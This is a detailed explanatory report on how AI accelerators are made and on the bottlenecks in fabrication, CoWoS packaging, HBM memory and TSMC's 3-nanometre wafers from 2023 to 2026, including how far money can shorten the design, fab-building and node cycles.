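# Chip fabrication as a limit on AI hardware, and whether AI can speed up new chips, process nodes and factories

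## How an AI chip is made, and how long each stage takes

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large arrays of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These companies design their accelerators and send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for its most critical machines, and the designers depend on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory that sits beside the processor. AI companies can therefore add new hardware only as fast as these few firms can produce it.

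A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. The fab cuts each wafer into pieces of patterned silicon called dies, and an accelerator may contain several. Yield is the share of dies that work. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3 ("3-nanometre") or N2 ("2-nanometre"). The number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.

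### From specification to tape-out

This section uses Nvidia's Blackwell chip as an example. It has 208 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on its 4NP process (Peddie, *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out*), which belongs to the 5-nanometre family. Placing that many transistors by hand is impractical, so engineers use specialised electronic design automation (EDA) software. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the path from first idea to volume production into thirteen stages, many of which overlap in practice.

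Planners first decide what the chip has to do and how much power and money it can use. They also give suppliers an early forecast of the wafers, memory and packaging the chip will need, because suppliers may otherwise sell out. Architects then split the chip into blocks, and engineers write code for each block describing how data moves between small storage elements on every tick of the chip's clock. In most large designs, only about 20 to 30% of this code is new. The rest comes from older chips or from vendors who license finished blocks.

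Checking the code takes more effort than writing it. Verification, which tests whether the design does what it should before it is manufactured, takes up to 70% of total project effort, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers run simulations with millions of random but valid inputs, and for the most sensitive blocks they use software that searches for a mathematical proof that the design is correct. Once they have met their coverage targets, they freeze the code. Other programs translate it into logic gates, place the gates on the die and wire them together. A last round of checks confirms that every signal arrives on time, that the supply voltage holds up across the die, and that the layout obeys the foundry's geometric rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. The company then sends the layout file to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

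The design cycle runs from specification to tape-out, and public figures for its length are rough. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, put it at "a year or longer" for leading AI chips, citing people who know the process. They add that Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first and the next two at intervals of 15 months. These intervals don't show how long each design took, since teams may work on successive chips in parallel. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to SemiWiki, though that lead time includes capacity planning as well as design. One to three years seems a fair range, with revisions of an existing chip at the short end.

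### Masks, and the months in the fab

Specialists use the layout file to make photomasks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip with light. A full set for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars. The fab then repeats a short sequence of steps many times. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, expose the coating to light through a mask, wash part of the coating away, and etch the uncovered film. Other steps implant impurities to change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, or clean it. The first layers form the transistors and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them.

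The finest layers need an EUV scanner, which prints with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these scanners for volume production. The first version of N3 had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number on N5, according to SemiAnalysis. All of this equipment stands in a cleanroom, a dust-controlled hall that has to exist before anyone can install the tools.

A wafer goes through each step whole, so a step takes about as long for a hundred dies as for one. Grunewald and Phenicie describe hundreds of steps, while Wong and colleagues describe thousands and say one pass through the fab takes three to four months. For 2-nanometre production, van Gerven (2025) gives 120 days as typical in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Wong and colleagues also give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first finished silicon, which is hard to reconcile with their three to four months unless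 those first small batches move faster than ordinary production.

The first silicon rarely goes on sale. Engineers mount it on test boards, look for faults, and work around what they can in firmware. Faults that firmware cannot fix require a new version of the chip. If changing the wiring layers is enough, the team replaces only some of the masks. If not, the design goes back through verification and usually needs a full new set of masks. Either way, the fab has to process more wafers, which adds months.

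### Testing, packaging and shipment

Finished wafers spend roughly one to four weeks in testing and cutting, and the good dies then go to packaging. Packaging is demanding for AI accelerators because it has to connect several chips as well as protect them. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), joins the processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on one silicon base. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so a larger processor has to combine several dies. The HBM sits beside the processor because ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board can't deliver data fast enough.

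A packaging failure is expensive because the dies and memory already attached are scrapped. The packages that survive go through final tests and burn-in, in which they run under heat, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to weed out chips likely to fail early. Nvidia can still use dies with a flaw in one processing unit, because it sells almost all its GPUs with some of those units switched off.

Other firms can do some of this work. Nvidia is working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL on the Blackwell wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab, Techzine reports. Server assembly follows. Two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace processor make up a module, and Nvidia sells a rack of these modules as the GB200 NVL72. A rack of the later Blackwell Ultra holds some 600,000 components and draws 120 kilowatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so a lack of cables, cooling or electricity can still delay the use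 of a finished accelerator.

The best public estimate of the delays comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. It assumes that TSMC makes the logic (processor) dies about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The designer must buy the HBM before packaging begins. Epoch AI's detailed methodology uses 10 weeks for logic instead of 16, counting from the completion of the wafer. Processing the wafer takes another three to four months, so it starts about half a year before shipment.

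### How few firms there are at each stage

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000 and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

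| Stage | Leading suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms with 74% | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | One firm with about 86% | not available |
| EUV scanners | ASML with 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Fabs in Taiwan with 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms with 100%, the largest about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC with about 90% | 8,100 |

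The fabrication figure is for a country, but TSMC alone has a similar share. Epoch AI puts it at 85 to 95% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below. The accelerator figure is consistent with Nvidia's share, which Grunewald and Phenicie put at 80 to 95%, excluding Google's TPUs because Google rents them out rather than selling them.

High market shares matter more because customers can't switch foundries quickly. A chip design is specific to one foundry's process, down to the ready-made logic cells that software assembles it from. Moving to another foundry means replacing those cells and redoing much of the work that depends on them, so a designer who finds TSMC full in the spring can't have the chip made elsewhere by autumn.

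### What sets the number of accelerators per month

An accelerator needs its processor dies, its memory and its place on the packaging line. Two of the three are worth nothing without the third, so monthly output equals the smallest of the numbers that each would allow:

**accelerators per month = the smallest of**

- **wafers:** wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator
- **HBM:** memory stacks per month ÷ stacks per accelerator
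- **packaging:** packaging wafers per month × packages per wafer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer has 20,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of the dies work, and each accelerator needs two. The wafers are then enough for 20,000 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 420,000 accelerators. Memory makers deliver 2.4 million stacks a month and each accelerator takes eight, which is enough for 300,000. The packaging line handles 16,000 wafers a month with 15 packages on each, so packaging limits output to 240,000 accelerators a month.

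| Change | Wafers allow | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Twice the wafers | 840,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Twice the HBM | 420,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Twice the packaging | 420,000 | 300,000 | 480,000 | 300,000 |
| Twice the packaging and HBM | 420,000 | 600,000 | 480,000 | 420,000 |

Doubling the wafer supply, the most expensive change on the list if it means a new fab, adds no accelerators. Doubling packaging adds only 25%, because memory then becomes the limit. If packaging and memory are both doubled, wafers become the limit. Raising a fab's yield from 70 to 80% would save the designer money but add no accelerators as long as packaging was the limit.

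Real shortages have followed this pattern. In 2025, packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips. The four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of packaging and memory, compared with about 10% of its advanced logic dies.

The simple formula leaves out packaging failures. Epoch AI uses three equations to work back from accelerators to components, and packaging yield appears in all of them because a failed package wastes dies, memory and packaging capacity. Packaging yield is therefore the only yield whose improvement raises output whichever stage is the bottleneck. Raising it from 90% to 95% gives about 5.6% more accelerators from the same inputs.

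Delays and inventory also complicate the formula. New packaging capacity affects shipments after about two months, while extra wafers take about six months from when they are started. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $3.8 billion of raw materials, much of which Epoch AI believes is HBM. Stocks like these let a company ship more chips than current deliveries of its scarcest input would allow, until the stocks run out.

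### Three cycles, and what money can do for each

The half-year from blank wafer to shipment applies when the design, the process and the factory already exist. Creating each one is a separate cycle.

The design cycle, from specification to tape-out, takes one to three years. The fab-building cycle runs from the decision to build a fab to volume production in it. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said construction takes two to three years and the ramp to full output another one to two, for a total of three to five. The node cycle runs from early research on a process node to volume production on it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes "five to seven years" to develop a technology such as A14, the node after N2, build the capacity and ramp it up.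 That figure includes building the factories, so adding the node and fab-building cycles together would count that time twice.

The node cycle takes five to seven years, but TSMC has usually released a major node about every two years because it develops several at once. A method that shortened one node's development by a year would bring that node forward by a year. It would speed up the whole series only if every later node were also developed faster.

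Two feedback loops depend on these cycles. In the chip technology feedback loop, AI improves chips, and the better chips provide more computing power for AI, which then improves chips further. This loop needs no more factories than before, and its speed depends on the design and node cycles. In the chip production feedback loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, whose output provides the computing power for more AI and more robots. The speed of this loop depends on the fab-building cycle.

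The industry already has plenty of money, so the time it still takes to make a chip is mostly time that spending has not been able to cut. Spending helps most with design. A company can rent thousands of processors to run simulations in the weeks before tape-out. It can also buy emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip about a thousand times faster than software simulation, so that programmers can start months before the silicon arrives. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars, which justifies nearly any such expense. Experienced engineers are harder to hire, since a third of the American semiconductor workforce is over 55 and too few graduates are joining.

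A customer can pay a fab for a "hot lot", a batch that goes to the front of the queue at every machine, and save several weeks. This makes other customers' wafers wait longer, so a fab cannot offer it to everyone. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises to finish an ordinary 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days and an urgent one in 15 by processing every wafer individually. When it made that promise in 2025, it had taped out a test chip and planned mass production for 2027, so the times were untested in volume production. Even if Rapidus achieves them, a faster line does not by itself produce more wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month has about 80,000 in progress if each takes 120 days and about 33,000 if each takes 50, but it finishes 20,000 a month either way.

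Spending more on construction mainly produces more fabs rather than faster ones. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and Wei had said in April that the company was working with builders and equipment suppliers to bring its schedule forward. TSMC can build many fabs at once this way, but Wei still put the time for any single fab at two to three years, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories, and as head of the leading foundry he has an obvious interest in discouraging newcomers. But the same schedule also leaves TSMC unable to serve customers who want to buy more today, so exaggerating it could lose the company business.

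The node cycle is probably the one that extra money shortens least. A development team learns by running wafers, measuring them and changing the recipe, and a full run takes about four months whatever the budget. A larger budget pays for more experiments in parallel, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. Partial runs that test only a few steps finish sooner, and simulation can rule out some bad ideas before the team tests them on wafers. In five years, a team can complete about fifteen full runs one after another.

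## Packaging and memory: the limits of 2023 to 2026

### Why packaging ran short first

Packaging was the first of an accelerator's three inputs to run short. Ordinary packaging mounts a die on an organic board, whose wiring is too coarse to connect a processor to its HBM. CoWoS uses a silicon base, called an interposer, with much denser wiring. Few products other than AI accelerators need CoWoS, so TSMC had little capacity when demand for accelerators rose sharply in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

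TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end figures from SemiWiki and the market-research firm TrendForce. By these figures, capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years.

Forecasters still underestimated how much capacity TSMC would add. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a newspaper estimate of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. In June 2025, the trade publication DIGITIMES put the figure at 88,000 and thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely, partly because American export rules would cut accelerator sales to China. By September 2026, the Taiwanese press expected 130,000 at the end of the year and 260,000 at the end of 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC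 CoWoS* (2026). These numbers come from leaks and analysts rather than from TSMC, but the estimate for the end of 2026 rose by almost half in fifteen months, an increase that would be very hard to achieve with wafer fabs.

### Why packaging lines are quicker to add

Much of the difference comes from the equipment. The wires on an interposer are wide enough for older lithography machines, so a packaging line needs no EUV scanners, which cost more than $150 million each, as TrendForce notes. Packaging equipment has lead times of at least seven to nine months (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Construction alone takes two to three years for a new fab.

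TSMC has also saved time by converting existing buildings. Its AP8 packaging plant in southern Taiwan is a factory it bought from the display maker Innolux in 2024, and it planned to start small-scale production there at the end of 2025. TrendForce reports that equipment was moving into AP8 and a second new plant, AP7, in the first quarter of 2026. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* says that TSMC is also refitting some of its old 6-inch and 8-inch wafer fabs, and that advanced packaging's share of its capital spending has risen from about 10% to 20%. Based on TSMC's budget at the start of 2026, that share comes to $10–11 billion.

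Better yields can add very little to packaging output now. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of packages fail, so even a perfect process would raise output by only about 2%.

Growth in wafers per month also overstates growth in the number of accelerators, because the packages are getting bigger. UDN reports that AP7 is due to make packages 9.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, with room for twelve or more HBM stacks. Each package would cover about 8,150 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it holds at most eight, and probably fewer because square packages waste space at the round edge. A designer that moves to larger packages may therefore need more packaging wafers to ship the same number of units, although each unit does more work.

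### What outside packagers and Intel add

Other companies have taken on some of TSMC's packaging work. CoWoS has two main steps. In the first, chip-on-wafer, the packager attaches the processor dies and memory to a wafer of interposers. In the second, on-substrate, it cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a board-like substrate. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, says that the Taiwanese packaging company ASE has grown mainly by taking over the on-substrate step and die testing. TSMC has also begun to outsource all of the packaging for some products with simpler wiring.

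ASE and SPIL are now building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from customers such as AMD, according to press reports cited by TrendForce (2026). A chip designer could then buy finished wafers from TSMC and send them to ASE or SPIL for the whole CoWoS process, without waiting for a place on TSMC's packaging lines. Investors cited by TrendForce (2026) expect such partners to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, on top of 120,000–140,000 at TSMC. They think this would narrow the gap between supply and demand from about 20% in June to about 10% by the end of the year.

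Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the organic base where neighbouring dies exchange data. Analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that the newest version, EMIB-T, could provide the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028, the latter about a sixth of what the same report expects from TSMC. EMIB-T suits the custom accelerators of companies such as Google and Amazon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that both are adopting EMIB to some degree.

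It is less clear whether packaging still limits output. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei, answering a question about EMIB, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Both descriptions can be right. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging than its supply of N3 wafers can fill, now that the main accelerators are moving to that node. Packaging lines sized this way run full even when wafers are the real limit. Nvidia has also booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. A smaller designer can therefore face a severe shortage even when the industry's total supply nearly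 meets demand.

### How Epoch AI measured the shortage

The best evidence on which inputs limited accelerators in 2025 is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of each input the four largest designers used. Chip companies don't publish unit sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, estimated prices and an assumed mix of products. For Nvidia and AMD, it then adjusts for inventory growth, since unsold and half-finished chips have already used wafers and perhaps memory and packaging. Finally, it uses estimates of die size, yield, packages per wafer and memory per chip to convert the number of chips into quantities of each input.

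Epoch AI builds the supply side separately for each component:

| Component | How Epoch AI estimates supply | Supply for 2025 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue at 3–5 nanometres ÷ wafer price, scaled up for other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the size of the market | about $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS | Year-end benchmarks, with a straight line drawn between them | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

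These figures cover periods that start and end earlier than the calendar year, to allow for manufacturing delays. Because many of the inputs are guesses, Epoch AI gives each a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. It reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

This puts the four designers' combined share at over 90% of CoWoS and HBM and about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI's announcement of its explorer gives 80–85% of CoWoS and about 11% of logic.

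The estimate has several weak points. Revenue is a poor guide to unit sales in quarters when a company sells two generations of chips at once. The calculation leaves out inventory held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their share. The simulation draws every input independently, so its intervals would be too narrow if several guesses were wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI finds that its annual totals agree with those of several analysts, but two of those analysts, SemiWiki and TrendForce, also supplied its CoWoS benchmarks. None of these problems seems large enough to close a gap between 90% and 12%.

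AI designers are almost the only buyers of CoWoS and HBM, so they would take most of what was sold even in a slack market. The CoWoS share is still informative because Epoch AI divides by capacity, and idle lines would have lowered it. For HBM, Epoch AI divides by the size of the market in dollars, so the HBM share is a poor guide to unused capacity. Part of the jump in the HBM share in early 2025 came from the loss of Chinese customers. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market. The fact that all three HBM makers have since sold out is better evidence of a shortage.

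Although AI chips used a small share of TSMC's advanced logic wafers, its advanced fabs were busy, mostly with chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, but more packaging or HBM had to come from new production lines.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, but each bit takes up about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives this as a "3-to-1 trade ratio". A maker that moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM therefore loses about three bits of DDR5 for every bit of HBM it gains.

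Part of the extra area goes to the thousands of vertical wires that pass through each die in a stack, taking up space that could store data. Stacking also compounds losses. In a hypothetical case where each die has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, a stack of eight works 92% of the time and a stack of twelve 89%. Google's and Amazon's newer accelerators are moving from eight-die to twelve-die stacks.

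Chiam and colleagues say that HBM4, which entered volume production in 2026, could widen the ratio to nearly four to one. HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack as HBM3E, and Nvidia wants each connection to run at about 11 gigabits per second, which memory makers struggle to reach with acceptable yields. Later generations will probably need still more area. Samsung executive Kim Jae-june said that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and many more metal layers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*.

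A modest amount of HBM therefore displaces a lot of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it needs a little over a fifth of the wafers, and if it takes four times as much, it needs about 28%. The first result is close to the 20% of DRAM wafers that *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) cites as AI's projected share.

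Each new accelerator also carries more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the H200's 141 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. It also finds that memory's share of that spending grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Allowing only for uncertainty about the price of HBM, the ranges for memory's share are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise looks real. The ranges overlap only if Epoch AI pushes all its cost estimates to opposite extremes.

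### Ordinary memory now competes with HBM

Memory makers used to have an obvious reason to shift wafers to HBM, which earned them more than ordinary DRAM. The shortage of ordinary DRAM has weakened that reason. By December 2025, Micron had agreed the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. But ordinary DRAM prices could keep rising, and by March profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues.

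Memory prices have kept rising since. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter of 2026. Micron's margin on memory for phones and PCs was 54% in autumn 2025. A year later, its margin on consumer memory was 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

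Designers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it. The investment bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). That would restore the incentive to make it. If memory is 63% of an accelerator's component cost, doubling its price raises the total component cost by 63%.

AI data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM. The Vera processor in Nvidia's new racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. Memory from the wafers that a manufacturer keeps for DDR5 may therefore still go into AI servers, and phone and PC makers are the customers most likely to go without.

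### The effect on phones and PCs

Samsung both sells memory and buys it for its own devices. In the third quarter of 2026, its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion). Its phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won despite higher revenue, because of rising costs, according to Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*. At Micron, only the division that supplies phones and PCs shipped less memory in the company's latest quarter.

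Some PC suppliers have turned to smaller memory modules. A standard DDR5 module has two independent halves and, with today's common memory dies, holds at least 16 gigabytes. Ke, an engineer at the computer maker Gigabyte, analyses modules that fill only one half and so need half as many dies. Using a model rather than measurements, he estimates that they would slow office work by 2–8% and programs that constantly move data, such as AI models running on the PC's own processor, by 40–60%. The modules don't work with AMD's current desktop platform.

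Lower sales of phones and PCs would free some memory for AI, but each bit of HBM takes three times as much wafer as a bit of the DRAM in those devices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If the same wafers were used for HBM, they would meet only about a quarter of that demand. In March, the researchers' base case was a fall of 10–15%, which they thought too small to change the overall balance.

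### What the memory makers expect

SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. In its October 2026 results, SK Hynix (2026) attributes this to the technical difficulty of the newest processes and the long time needed to build factories. The company told investors that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars to $62B* (2026). Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that, according to the company, demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver.

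Samsung is more cautious. It has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects the market to stay tight through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron expects supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026. Its chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, calls memory "the chief constraint in AI", ahead of logic chips and electricity, in The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

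These companies gain when customers fear a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix's claim about 2029 also includes orders still under negotiation, and its signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But customers have backed their forecasts by committing $32 billion to Micron under long-term agreements, most of it in cash deposits, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV scanners.

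The dates for new capacity support the view that relief is some way off:

| Company | New capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X fab at full capacity | End of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First phase of Yongin in full operation | 2027 |
| Micron | HBM packaging plant in Singapore | 2027 |
| Micron | First wafers from first new Idaho fab | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Second new Idaho fab in operation | End of 2028 |
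| Micron | First supply from New York | 2030 or later |

Samsung is raising its spending on chips by 62% this year, to 76.8 trillion won, but said its new fabs will take time. Micron's Bhatia expects the company's new fabs to take a few quarters after their first wafers to make a meaningful difference to the market. He adds that each new generation of DRAM technology now brings smaller gains, so the industry depends more on new factory space.

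SK Hynix has the cash to expand. At the end of September, it had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. It says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment to demand and profitability, so some of the shortage may come from caution about building too much. Micron has shown that a company can gain a little time. In December 2025, it moved its target for the first wafers from Idaho from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year. Larger additions take longer. When Micron raised its investment plans again in September 2026, it said that most of the extra construction spending would help provide cleanrooms in late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

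## TSMC's shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

Packaging and memory limited accelerator output in 2025, while processor wafers were easier to get. In 2026 the wafers ran short too. Nearly every new accelerator needs TSMC's N3 node, and Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis rank N3 wafers among the biggest limits on AI hardware that year.

### Why the main accelerators moved to N3 together

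N3 began as a node for phones and PCs. Its first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. A revised version, N3E, used far fewer EUV layers and was cheaper. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel adopted some version of N3, while most accelerators stayed on the older 5-nanometre family.

Accelerator designers have good reason to wait for a node to mature. Their dies are often close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so each one is much more likely than a phone chip to contain a defect. Designers must also choose a node more than a year before production. When they planned their 2026 chips, N3 was the most advanced node with a record in volume production. N2 entered volume production only at the end of 2025. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that N2 was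 so far suitable only for mobile chips, and that AMD was risking delays by using it early.

| Designer | Chip | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3P (its predecessor, Blackwell, uses 4NP) |
| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | N3E for v7, N3 family for v8 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P |
| AMD | MI350X and MI400 | N3, with N2 for some of the MI400's dies |

Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025. Amazon's first Trainium3 wafers entered the fab in early 2026, and Nvidia planned to release Rubin towards the end of the year. Other chips in the systems around these accelerators also use N3, including Nvidia's Vera processor and newest switch chips, and the signal processors in the latest optical links. TSMC also makes the bottom die of some HBM stacks on N3.

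### How the shortage fits the 2025 figures

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. In Chiam and colleagues' SemiAnalysis model, AI uses just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. Growth explains part of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things. Epoch AI's figure covers all production at 3 to 5 nanometres. In 2025 most accelerators came from the 5-nanometre part of that total, and the "vast majority" of N3 went to Apple, according to Patel. The SemiAnalysis figure covers N3 alone, and its AI share includes host processors and networking chips.

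The two can be roughly compared by converting to wafers. Supply-chain sources cited by TechNode put N3 capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2 million a year. AI's share of that, just under 60%, is 1.1–1.25 million wafers, about a third of the 3.2–3.5 million that Epoch AI used as its total for 2025. Growth in total supply since then would lower that fraction, but adding Blackwell's 5-nanometre-class wafers, which the N3 figure leaves out, would raise it. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore probably more than doubled in a year, even on Epoch AI's broader measure.

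AI designers also have less capacity left to take from phone and PC makers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use 86% of N3 output in 2027, leaving 14% for everything else.

### What the model and TSMC's results show

SemiAnalysis builds its estimates from chip designers' plans, wafer orders and data on fabs and data centres, and sells them to technology companies and hedge funds. TSMC doesn't publish the AI share of any node, so nobody outside the company can check the 60% figure directly. The 86% figure is even less certain, because it depends on how fast phone makers move to N2 and how much N3 capacity TSMC adds by then.

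In the same model, N3 runs at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because a fab's rated capacity is a planning figure, and TSMC is getting more wafers out of its lines than planned. It is also sending some layers to other fabs for processing, which frees machines on the N3 lines.

TSMC's quarterly results are consistent with this account, though they can't confirm the exact shares. The first two rows below come from TSMC's calls, and the third comes from 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October call. The last column is revenue multiplied by N3's share.

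| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC revenue | N3 share of wafer revenue | 5-nm share | Implied N3 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 25% | 36% | $9.0 billion |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 30% | 33% | $12.1 billion |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | $15.4 billion |

The implied figures are somewhat too high, because total revenue includes packaging and other services as well as wafers. The growth rate is more reliable: N3 revenue rose by about 70% in two quarters, if wafers' share of total revenue stayed the same. TechNode's sources expected TSMC to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. Even if every customer had already paid the full increase, TSMC would have needed to ship about 50% more N3 wafers to reach that revenue. Some of the growth is seasonal, since phone orders are weak at the start of the year, but N3 output was clearly growing fast while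 the shortage continued.

TSMC's descriptions of the shortage have varied. In November 2025 Wei said advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). He was speaking at an awards ceremony and didn't say which nodes he meant. Customers who expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too much and cut back during the year.

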